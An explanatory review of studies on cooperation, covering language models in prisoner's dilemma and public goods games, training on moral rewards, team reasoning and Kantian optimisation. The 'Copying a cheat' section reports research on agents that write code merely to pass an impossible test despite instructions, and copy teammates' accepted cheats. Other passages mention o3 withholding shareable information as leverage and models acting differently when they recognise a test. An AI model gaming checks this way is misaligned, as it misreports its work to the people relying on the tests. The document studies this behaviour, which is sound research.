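Developers train "reasoning" models to work through a problem at length before answering. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compares such models with ordinary ones from the same four companies. In its prisoner's dilemma, each player has 100 points and either keeps them or gives them to the other player, who receives double. Keeping them earns a player 100 points more than giving them away, whatever the other player does. Its public goods game is the four-player common fund described earlier, except that each player contributes either 100 points or nothing. Each model played each game 100 times, one round at a time. The table shows how often each model cooperated.

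| Ordinary model / reasoning model | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 95 / 16 | 96 / 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 96 / 3 | 100 / 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 3 / 0 | 23 / 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet / with extended thinking | 100 / 96 | 99 / 93 |

A player with an altruism weight of 1/2 will give in this prisoner's dilemma, so most of the non-reasoning models behaved as if they had at least that much concern for a stranger. DeepSeek-V3 was an exception and mostly defected. Reasoning lowered cooperation in all four model families, but hardly at all in Claude.

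The paired models may differ in other ways, so a test on GPT-4o alone is better evidence. When Li and Shirado had the model write out 15 steps of reasoning before answering, its cooperation rate in the public goods game fell from 96 percent to 33 percent. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again cut cooperation by more than half.

GPT-4o and o1 also played in groups of four for ten rounds. Groups of only GPT-4o earned over five times as much as groups of only o1. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on it, but everyone earned less as the number of o1 players rose. Over time, GPT-4o contributed less and o1 contributed more. In groups with two of each, cooperation ended below 50 percent.

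*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar split in a longer game. In each of 15 rounds, seven agents got 20 tokens apiece and chose to join either a group whose members could reward and punish one another or a group without sanctions. They then decided how much to contribute to their group's project. Each agent earned 52 tokens per round if all contributed everything and 40 if nobody contributed. Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about the same as the 18.3 that people contributed in the experiment that inspired the design. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4.

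Llama and people reached this result by different means. People punished more often than they rewarded, while Llama almost always rewarded. Llama and o1-mini still differed when the researchers changed the game's parameters or presented it as a story. But o3-mini, another reasoning model, gave more as its reasoning effort increased across three levels, from 9.3 tokens to 11.1 to 12.6. The highest figure comes from a single run, so this is only weak evidence that more reasoning does not always mean more selfishness.

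Li and Shirado suggest that ordinary models are generous because human raters rewarded prosocial answers during training. They trace the greed of reasoning models to techniques first developed for poker, a zero-sum game. That is speculative, and it doesn't explain why Claude kept cooperating. A simpler explanation may be that training on problems with correct answers makes a model more likely to look for one, and the textbook answer to a one-round dilemma is to defect. In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game, agents whose contributions collapsed cited the Nash equilibrium 32 percentage points more often than cooperative agents did. However, the explanations a model writes may not be the real causes of its choices.

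### What later models do

de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, tested Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, all of which can reason at length. Each model played 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma in which defecting gains 2 points against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, as in the running game. The partners followed one of two scripts. A generous partner always rewarded cooperation and often forgave defection, and an extortionate one cooperated just enough to make cooperating with it worthwhile.

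The models cooperated in 91 percent of rounds with generous partners and 18 percent with extortionate ones. They also cooperated more with a partner described beforehand as cooperative (62 percent) than with one described as competitive (42 percent). They behaved differently from the free-riders in Li and Shirado's 2025 experiments, but the comparison is loose because that study's main results come from single rounds, where players have no earlier move to reciprocate.

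The low cooperation rate with extortionists is surprising for a selfish player, because the extortioner described earlier for the running game leaves a constant cooperator better off than a constant defector. If the scripted partners worked the same way, the models gave up points by refusing to cooperate, like people who reject a low offer in the ultimatum game. They may simply have matched the partner's frequent defections, since tit-for-tat appears in several of their explanations.

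The last round again helps distinguish strategic reciprocity from a reciprocal preference. With generous partners, GPT-5.2 always defected in the last round, as a selfish planner would, while Claude 4.6 always cooperated. Claude generally defected against extortionists, so its behaviour resembles a reciprocal preference or inequity aversion more than fixed altruism. Gemini 3 always cooperated if the partner had a good reputation. Otherwise, it cooperated more when the picture of the partner's face shown after each round expressed cooperative emotions.

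*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports the same variety among 25 models from seven providers. Some cooperated to the end of a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, some defected only in round 10, and some defected from the start. Anthropic's models cooperated 69 to 72 percent of the time, and Google's 8 to 57 percent. The developer and the specific model now seem to predict cooperation better than whether the model uses reasoning.

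Some models even withhold help that they could give at no loss to themselves. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), agents could share information freely and no market existed, yet OpenAI's o3 described one piece of information as "a great bargaining chip". It used terms such as "leverage" and "negotiate" 373 times. A self-interested agent has no reason to withhold such help unless it expects something in exchange, so the idea of trading apparently came from o3 rather than from the task. GPT-4.1-mini rarely used such language but also performed poorly, because it wasn't competent enough at the task.

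The length of the visible history also affects cooperation in some models. *The Memory Curse* (2026) varied how many past rounds a model was shown. Without written reasoning, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99 percent of the time in the prisoner's dilemma when it was shown one past round and 25 percent when it was shown 80. Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-12B cooperated almost always, regardless of the number of rounds. Cooperation this consistent fits an altruist, a reciprocator with a cooperative partner, or a program that always picks the same option.

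### Preference, imitation or obedience

When a language model makes a generous move, it might be acting on something like a preference, following descriptions of a famous game in its training data, or doing what the prompt seems to ask. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tried to separate these explanations by changing the wording and payoffs of familiar games. The tests used 12 open models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card.

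In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, ten of the twelve models cooperated in at least 73 percent of rounds, and the other two almost never cooperated. None fell within the 20 to 50 percent typical of people. In a public goods game, eight of eleven models started with contributions close to the human average, but none ended near it. People's contributions usually fall over time, while seven of the models raised theirs. The models had apparently learned how people begin such games but not how people respond to one another.

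When Bin Tareaf reversed the order of the two actions in the prompt, Qwen3-14B cooperated 58 percentage points less and Llama-3.1 cooperated 40 points less. Real concern for others would not depend on which action came first, so some of the cooperation had nothing to do with the other player. However, such changes in form had a significant effect in only 8 of 71 comparisons, compared with 56 of 111 for changes to the prompt's information or instructions. Describing the player as self-interested eliminated cooperation in two models, and telling Qwen3-8B to reason step by step reduced it by 99 points.

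One test for memorised behaviour changed the ultimatum game so that a responder who rejected an offer got 40 points instead of nothing. A selfish responder should then reject any offer below 40. Only one model, the only one trained to reason, did so reliably. Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, so its cut-off was close to a third of the total, the level below which people often refuse. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, including 10 points when it could have had 40 by refusing. These two models are poor examples of either selfishness or fairness, because they weren't responding to the game's actual payoffs.

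De Melo and colleagues' larger models did better on a similar check. In a "harmony game", cooperating earns a player more whatever the partner does. An earlier generation of models cooperated only about 60 percent of the time, often because they were trying to match the partner. The later models cooperated every time, even with the kinds of partner they had mostly defected against in the prisoner's dilemma, so they were taking into account the payoffs as well as the partner's conduct. The researchers caution that the generations differ in training data, size and safety tuning, so reasoning may not be the cause of the improvement.

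Obedience is harder to rule out, because a prompt can supply the preference that an experimenter wants to measure. Telling a model to get as many points as it can makes self-interest part of the task. Li and Shirado left the goal open and told their models that the best strategy was uncertain. An explicit moral context doesn't guarantee moral behaviour. In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025), models playing repeated dilemmas often broke an ethical norm that conflicted with their payoffs, particularly when following it meant a large loss in payoff.

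The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* argues that more prisoner's dilemma experiments will reveal little about advanced agents. Models' training data includes descriptions of these games, their choices depend heavily on framing, and they may behave differently when they recognise a test. A model may also cooperate only because it is bad at pursuing goals, which would be falsely reassuring. The paper recommends measuring separate properties, such as altruism, spite and the ability to keep commitments, across many kinds of task.

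The results are still useful, but these objections mean that a cooperation rate describes a model together with its prompt, and that one model's rate is weak evidence about language models in general.

### Training on an explicit moral reward

Developers can also change where a model starts. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained Gemma2-2b, a small open model, on a repeated prisoner's dilemma with four different rewards:

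- The selfish reward was the model's own points.
- The utilitarian reward was both players' points added together.
- The deontological reward, named after the ethics of duty, was −3 for defecting against a partner who had cooperated in the previous round, and 0 otherwise.
- The combined reward was the model's own points minus the same penalty.

In the running game, a penalty of 3 exceeds the gain from defecting, as the fine of 3 did earlier. With the combined reward, a model that optimizes each round separately would therefore play tit-for-tat. The utilitarian reward is equivalent to an altruism weight of 1.

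The researchers called the actions "action1" and "action2" and never mentioned the prisoner's dilemma, so that the model couldn't rely on its earlier training on text about the game. With the selfish reward, it learned to defect against a tit-for-tat partner, probably because the training scored each move separately. Always defecting earned it 1 point per round, while always cooperating would have earned 3. With the deontological reward, it learned almost never to defect against a cooperator. Models trained first on the selfish reward and then for equally long on the moral reward ended up playing much like those trained only on the moral reward.

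Tennant and colleagues then tested the models on four other two-player games, with the actions renamed "action3" and "action4". The deontological model still rarely defected against a cooperator. The utilitarian model cooperated almost regardless of the payoffs. It did so even in a game where the players' total payoff was higher if they defected, so it had learned to cooperate rather than to maximise the total.

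The deontological result may also be less general than it looks. When the researchers swapped the meanings of the two training labels, the model's behaviour changed, so it had partly learned to respond to those particular words. In the tests with new labels, cooperating was again the lower-numbered action, and all the games used the original format.

Other attempts have used different kinds of training data. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) calculated how a selfish player and Alger and Weibull's *homo moralis* would each play a sequential prisoner's dilemma, then trained GPT-4o to give those answers. *MoralReason* (2025) rewarded a model for choosing the action that a given moral theory favours in a written dilemma. Training on utilitarianism or deontology shifted the model's choices on unfamiliar dilemmas towards that theory, but training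 on virtue ethics had little effect, apparently because the model already leaned towards it.

The strongest evidence of transfer comes from *Pedagogical Games*, in which a model trained only on numerical games took up to 35 percent fewer harmful actions in unrelated interactive environments. The games that produced this effect were repeated public goods games whose complexity suited the model's ability. Training on two-player reciprocity games did not carry over, so this result gives little support to the hope that tit-for-tat will teach a model to be considerate in general.

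### Copying a cheat

Agents that adjust their behavior to what others do can copy harmful behavior as easily as helpful behavior. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most of them running GPT-5.6-luna. Each agent got a programming problem with one test that no correct program could pass. Its instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test and told it to report a task it couldn't complete.

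Only 7 percent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' earlier submissions. Of those who saw that the automatic check had accepted a cheat, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, where nothing was labelled "accepted", 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

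Copying a teammate's cheat resembles the way people contribute less to a common fund when others contribute less. It isn't reciprocity in the sense used so far, because the cheat does the agent no harm and copying it punishes nobody. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat works as permission and also shows the agent a method that works. Both seem to matter. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 percent, so approval made a difference, but most agents still copied the cheat. Whether the cheat came from a teammate seems to matter less. All 84 agents copied it when it did, and 72 of 84 repeated it when the record presented it as their own earlier attempt.

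Catching cheats didn't stop cheating from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record also cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. With one unlabelled cheat in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 did after one warning and 2 after two. Once a cheat was marked as accepted in the record, 82 percent of agents cheated despite a warning.

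Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, and cites another study in which an earlier one, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

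## Should cooperation be the starting point of the model?

Some researchers think that a model of interacting agents should start from cooperation, instead of asking whether selfish agents will ever reach it, but they mean quite different things by this. Trivedi and colleagues want AI designers to begin with the fact that agents depend on one another. Economists and philosophers who study team reasoning want players to be able to ask what "we" should do. The psychologist Michael Tomasello makes the evolutionary claim that our ancestors came to need one another to get food and that this shaped how humans think. None of these claims implies the others. For example, a designer can accept that agents need testing among other agents and still give each one a selfish reward.

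### Designing for a world that reacts

Trivedi and colleagues imagine three rival AI reservation systems in San Francisco that make phantom bookings to secure tables for their own users. Restaurants respond by overbooking, and pricing programs raise prices to match the apparent demand. By the end of the evening, fully booked restaurants have empty tables, although every system has done what its designers specified.

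They blame a way of building AI that they call solipsistic, after the philosophical view that only one's own mind exists. It makes three assumptions:

- *Exogeneity*: the environment doesn't depend on the agent's policy.
- *Stationarity*: conditions after deployment match those in training.
- *Singleton framing*: one optimiser acts on the world, and other agents are just patterns for it to predict.

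A "solipsistic superintelligence" would be an extremely capable product of this approach, able to solve any problem that stays the same while it works.

Trivedi and colleagues argue that such a system undermines itself. Suppose that in past data, people cooperated in 80 percent of rounds of the running game. Based on these data, an agent that defects in a share *d* of rounds should average 3.2 + 1.8*d* points. It therefore learns to always defect, with a predicted average of 5 points per round. But if people react to how often it defects and cooperate with probability 0.8(1 − *d*), its actual average is 3.2 − 1.4*d* − 0.8*d*². Defecting half the time then earns 2.3 points instead of the predicted 4.1, and always defecting earns 1 instead of 5. Every change that raises the agent's score in training lowers its score in deployment, which is how Trivedi and colleagues define self-undermining.

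They show that this happens if other agents react strongly enough and their reactions hurt the agent. If the other agents hardly reacted, and cooperated with probability 0.8 − 0.2*d*, always defecting would still earn 4 points, compared with 3.2 for always cooperating. The argument therefore applies to agents whose partners can retaliate or leave. It may not apply to a system so powerful that nobody can do either, which is what worries many people about superintelligence.

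In their formal model, Trivedi and colleagues give each agent its own reward function, as in any Markov game, without asking for kinder preferences. Cooperation is an equilibrium property that emerges as agents adapt to one another. They use "cooperation" to mean the process by which a society settles on good equilibria and avoids bad ones, which can include competition. In the repeated running game, for instance, patient selfish players can settle into permanent cooperation or permanent defection. A new system that tips two players from cooperation into defection lowers their combined payoff by 6 points per round, even if the system works as intended.

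They want developers to test AI systems against people and programs that adapt, and to design institutions such as reputation systems alongside the agents. They also want developers to track how human skills change. Junior radiologists who learn from an AI system's annotations, for example, may start to miss the same things the system does, and the system may then learn from their approval of its mistakes.

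However, an agent that learns among other adapting agents won't necessarily cooperate. The opponent-shaping methods described earlier treat other agents as adaptive, yet one of them, M-FOS, used what it learned about a naive partner to extort that partner.

### Can prediction replace taking part?

Trivedi and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that even a very capable system could predict how everyone will respond to it. Deploying a new system creates situations for which no past data exist. People also react to predictions, as when voters turn out for a candidate whom the polls show losing. And there are too many possible combinations of behaviour to calculate. The usual shortcut is to treat other agents as a fixed part of the environment, but this brings back the original problem of assuming that they won't change their behaviour in response to the system.

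These are good reasons to expect errors, but they don't rule out prediction. A Nash equilibrium is a forecast that can stay true when everybody knows it. In a single round of the running game, telling two selfish players that both will defect gives neither a reason to do anything else. Prediction is harder when a game has several equilibria, because the forecast can influence which one the players reach.

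Trivedi and colleagues add that even a perfect predictor would lack legitimacy, because people need to be able to challenge decisions that affect them and to contribute what they know. People also disagree about values, and a system that optimises one objective settles those disagreements for them. This is a strong argument against letting such a system govern, but it doesn't show that the system would fail to cooperate.

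They cite the unforgiving play that Akata and colleagues found in early language models as evidence that greater capability won't solve the problem. This evidence is now out of date, because the later models that de Melo and colleagues tested usually cooperated with generous partners.

### Objections to changing course

Some critics would rather have one well-aligned system than many interacting ones, which can collude, deadlock or race each other to the bottom. Trivedi and colleagues reply that this is the wrong comparison, because even a single system has to operate among people, institutions and other programs. It would also be a single point of failure. This is a good answer to designers who ignore other agents, but it doesn't show that many systems are safer than one. When Vaid's agents cheated, for instance, they were usually copying a teammate who had got away with it.

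Other critics expect competition to produce cooperation without any special design, because users and regulators will reject systems that behave badly. Trivedi and colleagues answer that selection favours cooperation only if agents meet repeatedly, recognise each other and have reputations to lose, and if selection works before too much damage builds up. AI systems often don't satisfy these conditions, since they can deal anonymously or through intermediaries, and their owners can retrain them. This is Trivedi and colleagues' most convincing reply, and it agrees with the evolutionary models, where reciprocal agents do badly if selfish ones can pass for them.

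A third group would wait for evidence of serious failures. Trivedi and colleagues warn against waiting, because a technology is hard to change by the time its harms are undeniable. They point to the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading contributed to a sudden fall in US share prices, and to recommendation systems that have increased political polarisation. These examples show that systems can cause harm by interacting, but not that training those systems among adaptive agents would have prevented it, so the case for their alternative still rests mostly on theory.

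### Asking what "we" should do

Theories of team reasoning change what a player is trying to work out. Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Theories of Team Agency*, set out the basic version as an argument that each player can go through:

1. I am a member of this group.
2. Everyone in the group thinks of it as a single agent, and we all know this.
3. Everyone in the group wants to achieve its objective as fully as possible, and we all know this.
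4. One combination of actions achieves the objective best, and we all know which.
5. So I should do my part in that combination.

Suppose the group's objective in the running game is the average payoff, which is 4 if both players cooperate, 3 if only one does and 1 if neither does. Each player then concludes that they should cooperate. Their individual payoffs haven't changed, but each player now compares all four cells of the table, whereas an individual reasoner compares two actions while holding the other player's action fixed.

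The economist Ken Binmore called this kind of solution "a wrong analysis of the wrong game". He argued that if payoffs represent everything that governs a player's choices, a player who would defect against either of the other player's actions must defect. Gold and Sugden agree that this is true of someone who reasons as an individual, but they interpret the payoffs as what a player wants *as an individual*, and the same player may want something different as a member of a pair.

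Treating the pair as an agent can secure cooperation where giving each player the average payoff does not. The average is enough to make cooperation the better choice in the running game, but not in an example from Gold and Sugden. In their example, a lone defector gets 10 and its victim 0, while each player gets 8 if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. The average is 8 if both cooperate, 5 if only one does and 6 if neither does. Two players who each try to maximise the average can remain in mutual defection, because a player who switches to cooperation alone lowers the average from 6 to 5. Team reasoners choose the best combination directly, so they cooperate.

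Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, argue that most proposals to change players' preferences leave mutual defection as an equilibrium. Whether a proposal does so depends on the payoffs. In their example, the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, and giving both players' payoffs equal weight makes cooperation the better choice whatever the other player does, contrary to what they write.

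The game Hi-Lo provides a clearer case for team reasoning. Two players each choose "high" or "low". They get 2 points each if both choose high, 1 each if both choose low, and nothing if they choose differently. Nearly everyone chooses high, yet standard game theory implies only that you should choose whichever option you expect the other player to choose.

Altruism and inequity aversion don't explain why players choose high, because the players always get equal payoffs. Rabin's reciprocity doesn't explain it either, because if both players expect low, each is already giving the other as much as possible by choosing low. Team reasoners choose high because both choosing high is best for the pair.

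This partly answers the complaint that assuming cooperation explains nothing, since team reasoning explains a choice that these preferences cannot explain. But there are other explanations, such as a player expecting the other to choose at random and therefore preferring high, which would earn an average of 1 point instead of half a point. Gold and Colman report experimental evidence for team reasoning and for several rival explanations.

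### When the other player may not be on the team

The economist Michael Bacharach thought that people reason as a team when they happen to see a situation as a problem for "us". He compared this to seeing a drawing as either a duck or a rabbit. In the prisoner's dilemma, some people notice that both players would gain from cooperating, while others notice that their partner could double-cross them. This difference could explain why 40 to 50 percent of people typically cooperate in anonymous one-round experiments. But if a modeller sets the probability of seeing an "us" to match the share of people who cooperated, the model explains no more than one that adds a "warm glow" from cooperating, chosen after seeing the data.

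Bacharach's team reasoners allow for the chance that their partner reasons as an individual, and choose whatever is best for the pair on average. In Gold and Sugden's example, they cooperate only if they think the other player is more than 50 percent likely to be a team reasoner. In the running game, they cooperate however unlikely this is, because payoffs of 0 and 6 have a higher average than 1 and 1. A selfish partner can therefore exploit them as easily as it exploits a fixed altruist.

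Robert Sugden's version avoids this. His team reasoners do their part only if they have reason to believe that the others accept the same reasoning and will act on it. Gold and Sugden compare this to a treaty that binds the countries that have ratified it, but only once enough of them have. The assurance can come from a public promise or long experience of other people's cooperation. In later work, Sugden also required a joint plan to give each player more than they could guarantee themselves alone. In the running game, each player can guarantee themselves 1 point, so mutual cooperation qualifies but a plan that lets one player exploit the other does not.

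Sugden's version of team reasoning resembles reciprocity. Suppose a law forces Bob to cooperate. In Bacharach's version, Ann still cooperates, because an average of 4 is better than 3. In Sugden's version, Ann knows that Bob will cooperate, but she has no assurance that he is reasoning as a member of a team, so team reasoning gives her no reason to cooperate. In Rabin's model, she would also defect.

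Gold and Colman doubt that rationality alone can require people to identify with a group, and suggest that a duty to reason as a team would have to come from morality. They also reject the common argument that individuals come first because they are the ones who make choices. Strictly speaking, a person at a particular moment makes each choice, and most of us don't think that today's self may ignore the interests of tomorrow's.

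Someone also has to decide who belongs to the team. Two firms that ask what "we" should do about prices will keep them high, like the pricing programs that learned to collude. If high prices cost the customers more than the firms gain, a team that included the customers would want the firms to undercut each other. In the philosopher Donald Regan's version of team reasoning, cooperators aim at the good of all people, which would rule out a harmful cartel. Bacharach's theory treats the choice of group as a matter of psychology, so it permits such a cartel.

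Nandi and Eliott's warning about the moral overtones of the word "cooperation" applies here too, since a program could carry out all five steps of team reasoning for a cartel.

### Choosing what you would like everyone to do

The economist John Roemer also changes how players reason, but without treating the group as an agent. In *A theory of cooperation with an application to market socialism* (2017), he proposes that each player asks which strategy they would like both players to use. He calls this Kantian optimisation, after Immanuel Kant's principle that people should act only on rules they could want everybody to follow.

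A Kantian player in the running game cooperates because they would get 4 if both players cooperated and 1 if both defected. They don't consider the other player's payoff. Roemer thinks cooperation is more widespread than altruism. For example, two people may build a house together because each needs shelter, without caring whether the other has any. Alger and Weibull's *homo moralis* gives some weight to what would happen if both players acted alike, while Roemer's Kantian considers only that.

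Kantian players don't always cooperate. Suppose a lone defector in the running game gets 10 points instead of 6. If both players cooperate with probability *p*, each averages 1 + 8*p* − 5*p*² points. This average is highest, at 4.2 points, when *p* is 0.8, so a Kantian player would defect a fifth of the time. Both players then do better than if they always cooperated.

Roemer proves that in a large class of games, if all players choose the action they would want everyone to take, no other outcome can make a player better off without making someone else worse off. The games must be symmetric, and each player's payoff must always rise, or always fall, when others do more. Fishing in a shared lake is an example, because each person catches less when others fish more.

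The proof works by contradiction. Suppose everyone fishes at the Kantian level, and some other pattern would make someone better off and nobody worse off. If everyone else cut back to the level of the person who fishes least in this new pattern, that person would catch at least as much as before. This uniform level of fishing would be better than the Kantian level, or just as good with nobody gaining from the change. But the Kantian level is the best uniform level by definition, so no such pattern can exist.

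This assumes that other players reason the same way. If the other player defects regardless, a Kantian who cooperates gets nothing. Roemer accepts that the Nash equilibrium is the rational solution when players really meet only once. He thinks Kantian reasoning makes sense only where people trust each other because of past experience or shared conventions. He describes many people as conditional Kantians, who do their part only if enough others do.

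Conditional cooperation of this kind can be fragile. Imagine ten workers deciding whether to stay on strike. One will strike alone, another needs at least one other striker, a third needs two others, and so on up to a worker who needs all nine. All ten can strike together. But if the worker who needs two others turns selfish and goes back to work, the worker who needs nine drops out, then the one who needs eight, and so on until only the first two are still on strike.

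*Evolutionary Stability of Kantian Optimization* reports that Kantian players have an advantage over Nash players as long as they can tell whom they are playing. Otherwise, selection favours the Nash players, just as it favours selfish preferences when players cannot see each other's preferences.

Gold and Colman object that a Kantian would be confusing correlation with causation if they argued that, because similar people make similar choices, cooperating makes the other player likely to cooperate too. My choice may be evidence of what a similar person will do, but it doesn't affect what they do. But when the same policy controls two programs, changing that policy does change both players' moves.

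### When the players are unequal

Kantian reasoning becomes harder when people have different resources. In *Three Barriers to Kantian Cooperation under Inequality*, Sloev and Lianos (2026) study two people who divide their income between private spending and a common fund that benefits both. For example, one person might have an income of 12 and the other 18, with each person's welfare measured as the size of the fund multiplied by their own private spending.

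If each acts alone, the poorer person contributes 2 and the richer one 8. Suppose instead that both are Kantians. They might ask what would happen if everyone changed their *contributions* by the same proportion, in which case each gives half their income. Or they might ask what would happen if everyone changed their *private spending* by the same proportion. That leaves a total of 15 for private spending, which they could split equally.

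| | Welfare of poorer person | Welfare of richer person |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts alone | 100 | 100 |
| Both give half their income | 90 | 135 |
| Both keep the same amount | 112.5 | 112.5 |

Sloev and Lianos show that whenever the richer person has more than 1.25 times as much as the poorer person, the poorer person would rather not cooperate at all than give half. Even if both want to cooperate, they disagree about what "doing the same thing" means. If they choose to scale private spending, any feasible division of the 15 counts as a Kantian equilibrium, so they still have to bargain over it.

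Giving money to the poorer person first can help. If the richer person hands over 2, they have 14 and 16. When both then give half, their welfare is 105 and 120, so both do better than by acting alone. Grillo (2026) instead proposes a model of universal rules that guarantees everyone does better than in the Nash equilibrium. But people can still disagree about how to share the gain.

This problem doesn't arise in the running game because its payoffs are symmetric. A model that starts from what "we" want can therefore look more successful there than it would among people with different needs or incomes.

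### Did human cooperation come first?

Tomasello's argument is about what humans are like, not how players should reason. According to *Human thinking, shared intentionality, and egocentric biases*, he accepts that great apes can work out causes, predict what others will do and judge how much they themselves know. He calls this individual intentionality and thinks apes use it mainly to pursue their own needs in competition with others.

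Humans have shared intentionality, the ability to have a goal or a plan together. *Meaning as mentalization* uses the example of a walk to explain how this differs from merely having the same goal. Two people can be heading for the same place without walking there together.

Tomasello's group gave similar tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and children aged two and a half. *Trust and Cooperation* reports that the children and apes had similar abilities with space, objects and causes, but differed dramatically in social understanding and cooperation. In a 2006 experiment by Felix Warneken, Frances Chen and Tomasello, an adult began a joint activity and then stopped. Toddlers tried to get the adult to start again, but young chimpanzees did not. Katharina Hamann and colleagues found in 2011 that three-year-olds shared rewards more equally if they had worked together to get them, while chimpanzees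 did not.

Tomasello and colleagues proposed the interdependence hypothesis to explain how these differences evolved. According to *The Role of Ontogeny in the Evolution of Human Cooperation*, early humans came to depend on foraging together, probably from around two million years ago. Someone who needs a partner for the next hunt benefits from keeping that partner alive and well, and so has a reason to help even when the two aren't hunting. They may still be tempted to let somebody else help, but it is often safer to do it themselves.

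In the running game, a player who cooperates with a cooperator gives up 2 points, and the partner gains 4. If each point the partner gains is eventually worth at least half a point to the player, the player recovers at least those 2 points. This is the same threshold as for an altruism weight, but here the weight comes from the player's own stake in the partner's success.

The hypothesis begins with individuals whose reproductive success depends on others and explains why they would come to care about those others, so it doesn't take cooperation for granted. It is therefore a poor argument against starting from self-interest in models of evolution, but a better one against assuming that living people start out selfish and have to work out that cooperation benefits them before they cooperate.

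Some evidence supports the link between needing partners and helping them. *Information transfer efficiency differs in wild chimpanzees and bonobos* cites studies that found people are more generous in economic games and in sharing food if their society depends more on coordinated work. But such comparisons can't show what happened two million years ago.

Other researchers question the evolutionary explanation. *Life history impacts on infancy and the evolution of human social cognition* points out that natural selection cannot favor a trait for its future benefits, so the present benefits of cooperation don't explain why it evolved in our ancestors and not in those of chimpanzees. The anthropologist Sarah Hrdy traces cooperation to shared childcare, since infants who depended on several adults had to be good at winning their attention. According to *Intersubjectivity and the Emergence of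 Words*, Tomasello later acknowledged Hrdy's view.

Even if Tomasello is right, people who evolved to cooperate within a group may still fight other groups. Roemer, who draws on Tomasello's work, notes that early human societies were peaceful within small groups but went to war with one another.

### Behaving appropriately

Joel Leibo, one of Trivedi's co-authors, and colleagues proposed a different starting point in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024). In their theory, people mostly decide what to do by asking what someone like them does in a situation like this one, rather than by calculating rewards. They complete the pattern from what they have learned, much as a language model continues a text. People learn which behaviour is appropriate from others' approval and disapproval, which also keep the norms in place.

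On this view, how people play the running game depends on what they think the situation is. Two friends sharing the cost of a meal may cooperate without considering the alternative, but they might undercut each other if they ran competing shops, even if their altruism weights and reciprocal preferences stayed the same. The theory would also explain why renaming a game or describing its players differently can change how a language model plays.

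Like the broadest definition of utility, the theory can fit any behaviour if researchers decide what people considered appropriate only after seeing what they did. To test it, researchers would have to measure norms separately, for example by asking one group of people what is appropriate and using their answers to predict how another group will act.

Appropriateness doesn't guarantee cooperation either, because harmful behaviour can also become normal, as cheating did in some of Vaid's teams.
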